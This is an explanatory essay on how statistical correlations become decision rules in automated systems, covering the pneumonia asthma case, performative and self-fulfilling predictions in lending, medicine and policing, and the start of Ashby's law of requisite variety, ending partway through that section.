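# When statistical correlations become rules: automated control and freedom of decision

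## What does it mean for a correlation to become a rule?

Automated decision-making is the use of software to make decisions about people that clerks, doctors, judges or managers used to make, such as who gets a loan, a hospital bed or a job interview. Some of these systems apply rules that people wrote beforehand. Others derive their rules from records of past cases, by finding features that were correlated with some outcome and then treating new people according to the features they have. *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023) makes the same distinction. Software that allocates welfare benefits usually applies an existing policy in place of an official, while software that screens job applications develops the policy itself from past examples.

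Critics have worried about rules derived from data since the early days of cybernetics, the study of control and communication through feedback in machines, organisms and societies. They fear that systems using such rules act on a tendency as if it were settled, leaving people with fewer real choices. Testing that fear requires separating several ideas that people often conflate in everyday speech.

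### Correlation, cause, law and rule

Two things are correlated in a set of data when one is more or less common among cases with the other than among cases in general, whether or not one causes the other. Open umbrellas, for example, correlate with wet pavements, even though many pavements are wet with no umbrella in sight.

If a cause changes and everything else stays the same, its effect changes, or at least the effect's probability does. Open umbrellas and wet pavement are correlated because rain causes both, so closing the umbrellas would not dry the pavement.

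A law of nature, in the ordinary sense, holds without exception wherever its conditions are met. A single genuine exception shows that the supposed law was false or was stated too broadly.

Legal rules are also general, but they prescribe what people are to do. In *Rules and the Rule of Law*, the legal scholar Schauer (1991) contrasts the laws of New Jersey with the laws of gravity, which describe what happens. A driver who speeds does not prove the speed limit false, because the limit does not describe how people drive.

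Most prescriptions rest on a rough generalisation. Schauer's example is a minimum driving age of sixteen, whose purpose is to ensure that only responsible people drive. Age tracks responsibility imperfectly, so the rule excludes some careful fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. An official can treat the rule as a rule of thumb and return to its purpose whenever the two conflict, or she can follow the rule even when its purpose supports a different decision. Schauer calls a generalisation treated in the second way "entrenched", and on his account a rule exists only to the extent that its generalisation is entrenched. If a restaurant has a sign that forbids dogs, an official who treats it as a rule of thumb admits a well-behaved guide dog, while one who treats it as entrenched turns the dog away. Real institutions fall somewhere between these two approaches.

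A decision rule is an instruction that fixes what happens when a stated condition holds, for example "refuse if the score is below 600". It may have the force of law or exist only in a bank's software. Correlations have exceptions, unlike laws of nature. Exceptions to a decision rule are also common, but the rule applies to them exactly as it does to the standard case. Software can apply a generalisation more rigidly than an official does. A police officer may let a speeding driver go, but a program can only follow the branches that someone wrote into it.

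### From past records to an action

A pattern in archived data affects a person only after several steps, and someone makes a choice at each one. A mid-1990s research project at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon University illustrates these steps. The researchers wanted to lower health care costs by identifying pneumonia patients whom doctors could safely treat at home.

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) uses a database of 14,199 adults with pneumonia whom 78 American hospitals discharged in 1987 and 1988. The database held more than 250 findings, and clinicians picked out 46 that they knew or suspected were related to death, including age, asthma, heart rate and blood chemistry.

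The team then had to choose a target, the outcome to predict. It wanted to know which patients would do well at home, but no hospital record contains that. It instead predicted whether a patient died in hospital, using this as a proxy, a measurable substitute for the outcome of interest. *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) states the assumption behind this substitution, that patients at low risk of dying in hospital would not be at higher risk if doctors sent them home.

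To fit a model, a program searches the records for a pattern that reproduces the known outcomes. The team fitted its models to 9,847 patients and kept the other 4,352 for testing. Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that produces readable statements, for example that a patient under 23 with a blood oxygen pressure above 47.5 is at low risk.

Other models produce a score. In logistic regression, a standard statistical method, each feature adds points to a total *s* or takes points away, and the formula *p* = 1/(1 + e^(−*s*)) turns the total into a probability of death. Caruana, Lou and colleagues returned to the pneumonia data two decades later in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). In their paper, a total of −2.2 means a risk of about 10%, close to the average for these patients, and a total of 0 means 50%. The score expresses a correlation, namely how often patients with such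 findings died, and has not yet affected anyone.

A cut-off turns the score into a category. Suppose that calling a patient low risk who then dies is *c* times as bad as calling a patient high risk who then survives. For a patient with a probability of death *p*, the expected harm is *c* × *p* for the label "low risk" and 1 − *p* for the label "high risk". The low-risk label therefore has the lower expected harm when *p* is below 1/(1 + *c*). If the two errors are equally bad, the cut-off is 50%; if the first is thirty times as bad, it is about 3.2%. The records do not contain *c*, so somebody has to decide how bad each error is.

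Ambrosino and colleagues used a program that gave categories instead of probabilities, so they selected a new set of rules for each value of *c*. The choice made a very large difference on the test patients, 451 of whom had died.

| Cost ratio *c* | Patients called low risk | Deaths among them | Share of all patients classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,305 (98.9%) | 422 | 89.9% |
| 30 | 1,521 (34.9%) | 15 | 44.6% |
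| 80 | 287 (6.6%) | 1 | 16.9% |

The most accurate set of rules was useless because it classified nearly all patients as low risk, including most of those who died. The clinicians wanted a death rate of about 1% among patients labeled low risk. The rules reached that rate at a ratio of 30, but they then misclassified more than half of all patients, mostly by labeling survivors high risk.

The last step is to attach an action to each category. In his slides *Transparent ML*, Caruana (2017) pairs the risk categories with treatments. Low-risk patients get antibiotics at home and a request to call if they do not improve, while high-risk patients get a hospital bed. Other pairings were possible, such as a daily visit from a nurse. Cooper and colleagues meant the prediction to be one factor among several, alongside the expected time to recovery, the help available at home and the patient's own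 preferences.

A correlation becomes a rule if a hospital drops those other factors and decides by category alone. The hospital then has a threshold policy, a decision rule that acts on everyone whose predicted value lies above or below a cut-off. The original finding was that 15 of 1,521 patients with such features died. Under the rule, all 1,521 are sent home, including those 15.

Better data would reduce the number of such exceptions but not eliminate them. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, point out that models are usually trained to minimise average error and then judged by average performance, which guarantees nothing about a given individual. The user cannot list the exceptions in advance, because anyone who could would already know the right decisions and would not need the model. Cen and Raghavan concede that human decision-makers generalise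 too, but argue that software can repeat the same judgement across employers. An applicant who looks weak to one employer may appeal to another, but if all of them use the same software, the applicant can fail everywhere. Their example is hypothetical, and they do not measure how often this happens.

### The asthma rule

In the pneumonia project, rule learning found that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than pneumonia patients in general, which surprised the researchers. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients straight to intensive care, which worked so well that their death rate fell below average. Without hospital care, asthmatics are at much higher risk.

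The correlation was therefore real, and a model that reproduced it was in one sense right. A neural network from the same project, a type of model whose inner workings people cannot readily inspect, predicted deaths better than logistic regression did. On one dataset, it had an 86% chance of assigning a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived, compared with 77% for logistic regression. Tal (2023), in *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare*, attributes the fault to the target, meaning the outcome the model was trained to predict. The doctors needed to know how likely each patient would be to die if all patients received the same care. The records counted deaths correctly, but they showed who died when asthmatics received more care than other patients.

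Suppose a hospital had let the pattern decide who is admitted. A patient with asthma and pneumonia arrives, her risk score is low, and the hospital sends her home with antibiotics. She then misses the treatment that had made people like her look low-risk. *Interpretable machine learning* (2019) also concludes that using the model without examining it would have raised asthmatics' risk of dying. The error might also have stayed hidden, because the database covered only people in hospital and any later version would have left out deaths at home.

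None of this happened, because the researchers could read the rule learner's output and noticed the odd statement. They reasoned that the neural network must have learned the same pattern, and possibly others that no one could see, so they judged the network too risky to try on patients. They used logistic regression instead. It had also learned the asthma pattern, but a person could find the weight on asthma and change it.

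People also had to choose how to change the model. Caruana and colleagues mention setting the weight for asthma to zero, making it positive, or retraining the model without asthmatic patients. *Interpretability, Then What?* (2022), a paper on editing models by hand, removes the effect of asthma, which gives asthmatics an average risk. It calls this edit conservative because one could argue for a higher risk. More data of the same sort would not settle this choice. *A Survey on Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) suggests that a variable for intensive care would have revealed that asthma led to intensive care, which lowered the risk. This would have helped a human reader, but *Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (2020) warns that adding such a variable may not be enough to make a model's predictions reliable.

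The case is now standard in the literature, and the evidence for it is decent but incomplete. Ambrosino and colleagues did not report the asthma rule in their 1995 paper. The account comes from Caruana, who worked on the project, and his co-authors, who found the pattern again when they fitted a new model to the 14,199 patients. They also found similar patterns for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. The intensive care explanation is an inference, which Tal traces to conversations between the computer scientists and physicians.

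### Control by feedback

The pneumonia models used old records, which their outputs could not change. A feedback control system, by contrast, acts, measures the result, and adjusts its next action accordingly. A household thermostat is a simple example. A sensor measures the air temperature, and someone in the house chooses a set point, the value that the system tries to maintain, say 20 °C. The system subtracts the reading from the set point, so a reading of 18 °C gives a difference of two degrees. An actuator, here the switch on the boiler, turns the heat on while there is a difference and off when there is none. The heat warms the air, the sensor measures the new temperature, and the cycle repeats.

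The thermostat follows a decision rule, "heat if the room is below 20 °C", but it does not learn from data or make predictions. It is distinguished by its feedback loop, in which a system's output alters its own later input. It also uses the temperature of the air around its sensor as a proxy for the temperature of the room, so a lamp underneath the sensor can leave the rest of the room cold.

A hospital could build a feedback loop around the pneumonia score. It would record deaths among the patients it sent home, compare the rate with the 1% the clinicians had wanted, and tighten the cut-off whenever the rate rose above that. The 1% would be the set point, the death records the sensor, and the admissions desk the actuator. A feedback loop can also arise unintentionally, without a chosen set point, if engineers refit a model every year to records shaped by its own decisions.

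### Four degrees of automation

The same model with the same cut-off can have very different amounts of power over a patient, depending on what the hospital lets it do.

At the lowest degree, the system advises. It shows the doctor a risk of 2%, and the doctor decides. Ambrosino and colleagues pictured their model being used this way, by physicians unsure about home treatment.

A system that sets a default goes further. The form on the doctor's screen already reads "treat at home", and the doctor can sign it or change the entry. Nothing happens without a signature, but agreeing now takes less effort than disagreeing.

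At the next degree, the system acts unless someone stops it. It books the discharge itself, and the patient goes home at noon if no one objects before then. Under the first two arrangements, not objecting had no effect.

A correlation is a rule in the fullest sense when an automated system acts on it and no one in a position to care can stop the system. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a textbook chapter, describes a social media user whom an automated system has locked out for breaking the platform's rules. He insists that he did nothing wrong, but the platform gives him no details and no way to appeal.

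These degrees describe the formal arrangement, and practice can differ from it. A doctor who signs every form unread has left the decision to the software. The term "automated decision" therefore covers any decision about a person that software produces with no human judgement or only nominal judgement.

### The worry as an argument

Laniuk (2020), in *Freedom in the Society of Control*, gives the critics' fear a recent form. He takes over the philosopher Gilles Deleuze's idea of a "society of control", in which automatic switches convert data about people into decisions such as accept or decline. These switches, he argues, tie individuals to the social positions they started from and put their lives under the direction of forces they do not control. The general worry can take the form of four premises:

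1. Automated systems learn correlations.
2. They apply those correlations as rules.
3. Applying the rules reproduces the pattern and closes alternatives.
4. Closing alternatives in this way makes people less free.

If all four hold, people become less free as such systems decide more about them.

Premises 1 and 2 need different kinds of evidence, because the first is about what a model contains and the second is about what an institution does with it. A risk score becomes a rule in Schauer's sense when it triggers a discharge that no one can stop, but not while a doctor still weighs it against the patient's wishes.

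Premise 3 claims both that a rule closes alternatives and that it reproduces the pattern behind it, but the first can be true without the second. If the asthma rule had governed admissions, it would have closed an alternative by denying asthmatics a hospital bed. It would not have reproduced the pattern, because asthmatics sent home would have died more often than before. The critics have in mind a different case, predictions that come true because someone acts on them.

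Premise 4 depends on what freedom is. It may be the range of actions open to a person, or the absence of subjection to someone else's unchecked power. The textbook chapter also describes a defendant who fully intends to appear in court, but whom a system classes, based on how similar people behaved, as likely to miss his date. If a judge detains him on that basis, he loses options on either account. If the judge reads the score but releases him, he keeps his options, and it is less obvious whether the prediction has reduced his freedom.

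## How can acting on a prediction make it come true?

A bank that expects a borrower to default may charge her a higher interest rate and so make her more likely to default. A prediction is called performative if using it changes the outcomes it predicts. It is self-fulfilling if using it makes it come true or look at least as accurate as before. It can also be self-defeating, as when a navigation app predicts light traffic on a road and drivers switch to that road and fill it.

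The problem is older than machine learning. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy, because any forecast with enough authority would change what people did. In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, replied that a public forecast can still be correct. Let *ŷ* be the published forecast and *R*(*ŷ*) the outcome that follows from publishing it, both between 0 and 1. The forecast is correct if *R*(*ŷ*) = *ŷ*. At a forecast of 0 the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at a forecast of 1 it cannot be higher. If *R* has no sudden jumps, the two must be equal for at least one forecast from 0 to 1.

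A self-fulfilling forecast is correct about what happens once people have heard it, but it may be quite wrong about what would have happened if they hadn't.

### A loan model that creates half of the risk

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) extends this reasoning to machine learning and opens with the bank example. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose 5% of a bank's borrowers default when everyone pays the basic interest rate. The bank then starts to charge more interest when its model predicts more risk, and the extra interest raises the true default rate to 5% plus half the predicted rate. The bank trains its first model on the old records and retrains it each year on the latest ones.

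| Year | Predicted default rate | Actual default rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7.5% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 8.75% |
| 3 | 8.75% | 9.375% |
| 4 | 9.375% | about 9.7% |
| Eventually | 10% | 10% |

The prediction is too low every year, but the error halves each time. It disappears when the prediction reaches 10%, because 5% plus half of 10% is 10%. From then on the model looks exact. But only 5% of borrowers would default at the basic rate, so the model's own effect accounts for half the defaults, or 50 per 1,000 borrowers.

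The bank cannot see this in its current records, because nobody in them pays the basic rate. Its old records show a lower default rate, but the bank could easily blame the increase since then on a weaker economy or riskier customers. Perdomo and colleagues note that engineers usually treat such a change as an ordinary shift in the data and retrain the model.

The stronger the feedback, the larger the effect. If each point of predicted risk added 0.9 points to the true risk, the default rate would settle at 50%. If each point added a full point or more, the rate would keep climbing until everyone defaulted.

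### Stable models and optimal models

To state this generally, Perdomo and colleagues write *θ* for a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its predictions. The loan example has only one parameter, the predicted default rate. A single case *Z* consists of a person's features *X* and outcome *Y*. *D*(*θ*) is the distribution of cases once the model is in use, meaning how common each combination of features and outcome is. Standard machine learning assumes that this distribution stays the same whatever model people use, but here it depends on *θ*.

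The loss, *ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*), is a number that measures how badly the model predicts one case. The performative risk is the average loss over the cases that arise when the model is in use:

PR(*θ*) = E[*ℓ*(*Z*; *θ*)], with *Z* drawn from *D*(*θ*)

E stands for the average. The parameters appear twice in this formula because they affect both the predictions and the cases used to score them.

A model is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower average loss on the data that this model produces. Retraining a stable model on that data returns the same model, as with the loan model at 10%. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest performative risk, which is a model's average loss on the data that it would itself produce.

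The stable model and the optimal model can differ. Suppose the loss in the loan example is the squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 for a default and 0 for repayment. At the stable prediction of 10%, the average loss is 0.09. If the model instead predicted 0% for everyone, the bank would charge no extra interest, 5% would default and the average loss would be 0.05. This is the lowest possible loss, so 0% is the optimal prediction, even though it is five percentage points below the resulting default rate. Retraining would never lead to this model, because a bank that predicted 0% and saw 5% default would raise its prediction to 5%.

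The optimal model happens to be better for borrowers here, but optimality is defined only by prediction error. Perdomo and colleagues give an example with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the model's own prediction. Suppose heads would come up 60% of the time if predictions had no effect, and each percentage point the model predicts above 50% raises the true rate by a quarter of a point. The stable model predicts about 63.3%, which matches the true rate. The optimal model predicts 70%, but the true rate rises only to 65%. The optimal model is overconfident, but its average loss is slightly lower (0.230 against 0.232) because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict.

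Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore distinguish two ways to reduce performative risk: learning, which means fitting the current data better, and steering, which means pushing people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. They call the extent to which a firm can steer people its performative power. They also compare stable models to echo chambers, since the data that a stable model produces give no reason to doubt it. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) describes predictors that shape outcomes even though no feasible computation can distinguish their predictions from the true outcomes, and asks whether such predictors are of any value.

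### When retraining settles down

Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining reaches a single stable model if three quantities are in the right proportion.

The first, *ε* (epsilon), is the population's sensitivity. It is the most the distribution can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The theorem measures this movement by the "earth mover's distance", which treats probability like a heap of soil and multiplies the amount moved by how far it has to move. In the loan example *ε* is 0.5, because raising the prediction by one percentage point moves half a percent of borrowers from repayment to default.

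The other two describe the loss. Strong convexity, *γ* (gamma), measures how steeply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, so a large *γ* means the best model has a clearly lower loss than models near it. Smoothness, *β* (beta), limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as data or parameters change. A large *β* means a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

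Retraining converges if *ε* < *γ*/*β*. Each round then multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most *εβ*/*γ*, which is below 1. For the squared loss in the loan example, *β* and *γ* are both 2, so the factor equals *ε*. Since *ε* is 0.5, the distance halves each year in the table.

Retraining may never settle if the loss is not strongly convex or not smooth, or if *ε* is too large. Perdomo and colleagues also proved that stable and optimal models lie within a certain distance of each other when the loss is strongly convex and does not change too abruptly with the data. But that distance can be large. In the loan example, their formula allows a gap of up to 50 percentage points, and the actual gap is ten. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) also warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that stable models can be far from optimal.

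Engineers choose the loss, so they can work out *β* and *γ*. They usually don't know *ε*, because it depends on how people react. The theorem also assumes that a given model always produces the same distribution, regardless of which models the bank used before it or how often. That assumption fails if a borrower's first default ruins her credit record.

The framework also leaves out the case in which nobody uses a model, as Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij observe in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024). It compares models in use only with each other, so it cannot express the effect of introducing a model, which in the loan example is five extra defaults per hundred borrowers.

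### How a harmful model can look more accurate

In medicine, a model can harm patients while its measured accuracy improves. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem.

Their measure of accuracy is the AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who had the predicted outcome than to a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. The pneumonia project's neural network had an AUC of 0.86.

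In this simplified setting, patients fall into two groups, and the outcome either happens or does not. Before the model is deployed, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only patients whose predicted probability of the outcome is above a cut-off. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model harmful if this change makes the expected outcome worse for some group. They call it self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises after deployment.

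Their main example is a hospital that offers radiotherapy to people with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, and experts advise giving it to fewer patients. The hospital decides to keep it for those likely to live longest, for whom the side effects seem easier to justify. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they no longer get the treatment. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital has withdrawn radiotherapy from the patients it helped.

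Invented numbers make the effect clear. Suppose there are 100 patients in each group, and that radiotherapy does nothing for slow tumours.

| | Everyone treated | Only slow tumours treated |
|---|---|---|
| Survivors among 100 patients with slow tumours | 70 | 70 |
| Survivors among 100 patients with fast tumours | 50 | 30 |
| Overall survival | 60% | 50% |
| AUC | about 0.60 | 0.70 |

The AUC is calculated from every possible pair of a survivor and a patient who died. It is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly, with each tie counted as half. Before the change there were 120 survivors and 80 deaths, which makes 9,600 pairs. The model ranks a pair correctly if the survivor had a slow tumour and the other patient a fast one, which is true of 70 × 50 = 3,500 pairs. Another 4,600 pairs are ties, because both patients had the same kind of tumour. The AUC is therefore (3,500 + 2,300)/9,600,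 or about 0.60. After the change there are 100 survivors and 100 deaths. Of the 10,000 pairs, 4,900 are correct and 4,200 are ties, so the AUC is 0.70.

Twenty more patients have died, and the model now ranks patients better because the two groups differ more. A hospital that monitored only the AUC would think the new policy was a success.

The example is hypothetical, though van Amsterdam and colleagues base the claim about fast-growing tumours on a 1966 study of tumour growth and radiosensitivity. They also cite small cell lung cancer, where doctors use prognostic scores to avoid overtreating patients with a poor outlook. This shows that such policies exist, but not that the lung cancer policy does harm.

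### When a rising AUC is good news

A higher AUC does not always mean harm. Only one group's treatment changes in this setting, so the AUC rises if the change widens the difference between the groups and falls if it narrows it. Whether that is good depends on which group changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list eight cases:

| Whom doctors treat under the model | Whom they treated before | If the AUC rose | If the AUC fell |
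|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harmful | Beneficial |
| Patients with a good outlook | No one | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Beneficial | Harmful |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harmful | Beneficial |

The radiotherapy example belongs in the first row. Patients with a poor outlook lost their treatment, so a wider difference can only mean they did worse. In the second row, patients with a good outlook gain a treatment, so a wider difference means they did better. In the last row, high-risk patients gain a treatment. If it works, their outcomes move closer to everyone else's and the AUC falls.

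In this setting, if a treatment helps both groups and doctors reserve it for patients with a good predicted outlook, the model is always self-fulfilling. This holds whether its AUC on the old records was high or low, so testing a model on past patients cannot rule the problem out. In numerical experiments with treatment effects of ordinary size, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful policies that raised the AUC by more than 0.1.

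The table is less useful outside this setting. Most hospitals treat some patients and not others before they adopt a model, and most models use many features. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave those cases to later work. They suggest using the table to look for past harm where a hospital deployed a model without a proper trial, but advise against relying on it for new models.

### Why good calibration can mean that nothing changed

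The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it doesn't measure calibration, which is how well the predicted probabilities match actual outcomes. In a calibrated model, for example, 70% of the patients with a predicted 70% chance of survival do survive.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model calibrated both before and after a hospital starts to use it has had no effect on the outcome, though it seems natural to want such a model. If the model was calibrated on the old records, its prediction for each group equals that group's survival under the old policy. If it is still calibrated afterwards, the same prediction also equals survival under the new policy. Survival must therefore be the same under both, so either the group's treatment did not change or the change made no difference to survival.

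The proof by van Amsterdam and colleagues covers only the outcome that the model predicts, so their conclusion that such a model is useless for treatment decisions goes a little too far. If the hospital had instead withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow tumours, their survival would have stayed at 70% and the model would have remained calibrated, but those patients would have been better off without the side effects.

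A calibration check would have caught the problem in the original example, because the model predicts 50% survival for fast tumours and only 30% of those patients now survive. But if the hospital retrains the model, the new one predicts 30%, the hospital keeps withholding treatment, and 30% survive. The model is now calibrated, has an AUC of 0.70 and is performatively stable, but the new records don't show that 50% of these patients could have survived with treatment.

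A stable rule can also remain in use after the facts behind it have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a hypothetical rule for ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The rule denies ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%, which might exclude people with severe lung failure after a stem-cell transplant. Their survival could then get worse because they no longer receive ECMO. If the technology later improved enough to save them, the hospital would not find out, because it would have no recent cases.

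Even complete records may not show whether a particular prediction made itself true. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes "transformative" prophecies, which change the outcome, from "operative" ones, which change only how it comes about. Suppose doctors withdraw life support because a model predicts that a patient will die, and she dies. The records would be the same whether she would have recovered with treatment or died anyway a few days later.

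*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions influenced, and learning from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor prediction. This leaves less data to learn from. Those patients may also be unusual, since doctors presumably had some reason to keep treating them.

### Police records and patrols

In the loan and radiotherapy examples, the prediction changed what happened to people. In policing, a prediction can appear to come true even if the amount of crime stays the same, because officers record more crime in the places they visit.

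Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, studied this with police records of drug crime in Oakland, California. They ran a published version of the algorithm behind PredPol, a commercial program that forecasts where crime will happen. They also used a national survey to estimate where people in Oakland used drugs. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but the algorithm would have sent officers mainly to a few largely poor and non-white areas where police had already recorded many drug offences. When Lum and Isaac simulated patrols that increased recorded crime in the targeted areas, the algorithm rated crime there as even more likely.

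*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) explained the mechanism with a mathematical model. An urn contains balls of two colours, one colour for each district. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and officers patrol the district of that colour. If they discover a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. Crime in the other district that day adds no ball. If one district has even slightly more crime, almost all patrols eventually go there.

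As a simplified example, suppose district A has 10% more crime than district B, and the police start by patrolling both equally. Each year they divide their patrols in proportion to the crimes they discovered in each district the year before. Discoveries are proportional to both crime and patrols, so the ratio of patrols in A to patrols in B grows by 10% a year. After ten years, A gets about 72% of the patrols, although it has only 52% of the crime. If both districts had equal crime but the police started with a 60/40 split, 60% of the crimes they discovered would always be in the first district, so they would never have a reason to change the split.

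Ensign and colleagues found that including crimes reported by residents weakens this feedback but does not remove it. They proposed giving less weight to a discovered crime the more likely officers were to patrol that district, which corrects for the extra patrols.

Both studies provide evidence about algorithms fed with police data, but neither measures what happened in a real city after its police adopted one. Patrols may also deter crime, as Perdomo and colleagues mention. If patrols deter more crime than they uncover, recorded crime will fall in the targeted district, and acting on the prediction will make it wrong.

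### People who were refused

A lender that refuses an applicant never learns whether she would have repaid. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, describes this as one kind of feedback loop. After a bank uses a model to decide which loans to approve, its later data may cover only those loans.

When a model overestimates applicants' risk and the bank refuses them, the error can last indefinitely because the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. Suppose two groups of applicants both have a true default rate of 8%, and the bank lends to anyone whose predicted rate is below 10%. Its model wrongly predicts 4% for the first group and 12% for the second. The bank lends to the first group, loses more money than it expected, and corrects the prediction after seeing 8% default. It refuses everyone in the second group, so it gets no data about them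 and keeps predicting 12%.

The 12% prediction is false, and acting on it has not made it true, but the bank has no occasion to discover the error. The bank's rule closes an alternative without reproducing a pattern, as the asthma rule would have done. Anyone who saw only the bank's records would conclude that the model performs well, because everyone it misjudged is missing from them.

One solution is to approve some applicants below the cut-off at random and see how many repay. This costs the lender money if the model was right, and in medicine or criminal justice it may harm other people. Fybish and Susnjak raise a similar concern about hospitals that withhold a recommended treatment from some patients to collect unbiased data.

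### Predictions that defeat themselves

People often make predictions in the hope of proving them wrong. Fybish and Susnjak use the example of a hospital that predicts which patients are likely to be readmitted soon after they go home. The hospital gives high-risk patients extra follow-up care, and if the care works, fewer of them come back. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), describes American school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate so that schools can help them.

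The critics' third premise fails in these cases. The school still applies a correlation, perhaps as a strict rule, but doing so breaks the pattern the rule came from and gives students a better chance of a diploma. The radiotherapy case differs in the action attached to the score. People with the worst predictions tend to do better than predicted if they are given an effective treatment, and tend to do as badly as predicted if it is taken away.

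A model can appear to perform worse because acting on its predictions helped patients. If a high-risk group's outcomes improve, they become more like everyone else's, the AUC falls, and the hospital may abandon a policy that was saving lives. Van Amsterdam and colleagues call this the "beneficial self-defeating" case. Fybish and Susnjak note a similar problem with epidemic forecasts. If a warning leads people to take precautions and the epidemic turns out to be mild, the public may conclude that the forecasters were wrong and ignore them next time.

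Retraining can then undo the benefit. Suppose a hospital gives follow-up care to patients whose predicted risk of readmission is above 30%. One group has a risk of 40%, which the care reduces to 20%. When the hospital retrains its model on the new records, the model predicts 20% for this group, so the group no longer qualifies for follow-up and its risk goes back to 40%. After the next retraining, it qualifies again. Perdomo and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which an outcome always happens if its predicted probability is below one half and never happens otherwise. The retrained model alternates between predicting 1 and 0 forever, because no stable model exists.

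The remedy is to predict what would happen under each possible action. The hospital's model would then give this group a risk of 40% without follow-up and 20% with it, so the hospital could see how much follow-up lowers the risk. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest that a bank could predict default separately for each interest rate. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend such models for treatment decisions, but ordinary records are not enough to build them. The models require either large randomised trials or data in which researchers have measured everything that affected both the treatment and the outcome.

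### How much have researchers measured?

The mathematics of performative prediction is much more developed than its measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no research that has measured a distribution map, the relationship between models and the data they produce, in real deployments. Researchers would have to deploy many different models and record how people reacted to each, which could be very expensive or unethical. People may also take years to react. Loan applicants, for example, need time to work out what a new model rewards.

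Most experiments combine real data with an invented reaction to the predictions. Perdomo and colleagues used actual credit records but assumed a formula for how applicants would change features such as their number of open credit lines. They also assumed that these changes would not affect who defaulted. Such experiments can test whether an algorithm converges under the assumed reaction, but not how strongly real borrowers react.

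The evidence is somewhat better for cases where a prediction changes only the outcome and not the person's recorded features, as with graduation. Kehrenberg and colleagues cite two papers of this type that used real data, although neither was mainly about performative prediction and neither dataset is public. Fybish and Susnjak cite medical research in which self-fulfilling judgements about resuscitation affected whether patients survived. This evidence supports the mechanism but does not show how often deployed models have this effect.

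More records from the same model may not help. If a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same features, nobody can tell from its records how those people would have fared with a different prediction. Kehrenberg and colleagues call this a lack of coverage. Comparing outcomes before and after deployment is also unreliable, because treatments, patients and other policies change over the same period.

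Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster randomised trial, in which researchers randomly choose which doctors can use the model and then compare patient outcomes between the two groups. A bank could do something similar by charging a random sample of borrowers the basic interest rate whatever their score. In the invented loan example, 5% of that sample would default, compared with 10% of everyone else.

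## When does a control system reduce the choices of the people inside it?

The bank in the loan example changed how many borrowers defaulted without aiming for a particular number. A control system has a target, and it cancels whatever would push the result away from that target. A household thermostat makes up for cold weather, but it also makes up for a person who opens a window, so her action has little effect on the room's temperature.

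W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist and one of the founders of cybernetics, gave the name "law of requisite variety" to the mathematical limit on how much variation a control system can cancel. The law can also be used to measure how much influence a person keeps over a system she lives or works in.

### The law of requisite variety

Variety is the number of distinguishable states something can take. Ashby (1956), in *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, described regulation as a game between two players, a disturbance D and a regulator R. D picks a row of a table, R sees the choice and picks a column, and the cell where the row and column meet gives the outcome.

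Suppose the weather cools a room by a whole number of degrees from 0 to 7. The room would otherwise be at its target temperature of 20 °C. The heater has four settings, which add 0, 2, 4 or 6 degrees. The table shows the resulting room temperatures, with bold type marking the heater's best setting for each amount of cooling.

| Weather cools the room by | Heater adds 0 | Heater adds 2 | Heater adds 4 | Heater adds 6 |
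|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **20** | 22 | 24 | 26 |
| 1 | **19** | 21 | 23 | 25 |
| 2 | 18 | **20** | 22 | 24 |
| 3 | 17 | **19** | 21 | 23 |
| 4 | 16 | 18 | **20** | 22 |
| 5 | 15 | 17 | **19** | 21 |
| 6 | 14 | 16 | 18 | **20** |
| 7 | 13 | 15 | 17 | **19** |

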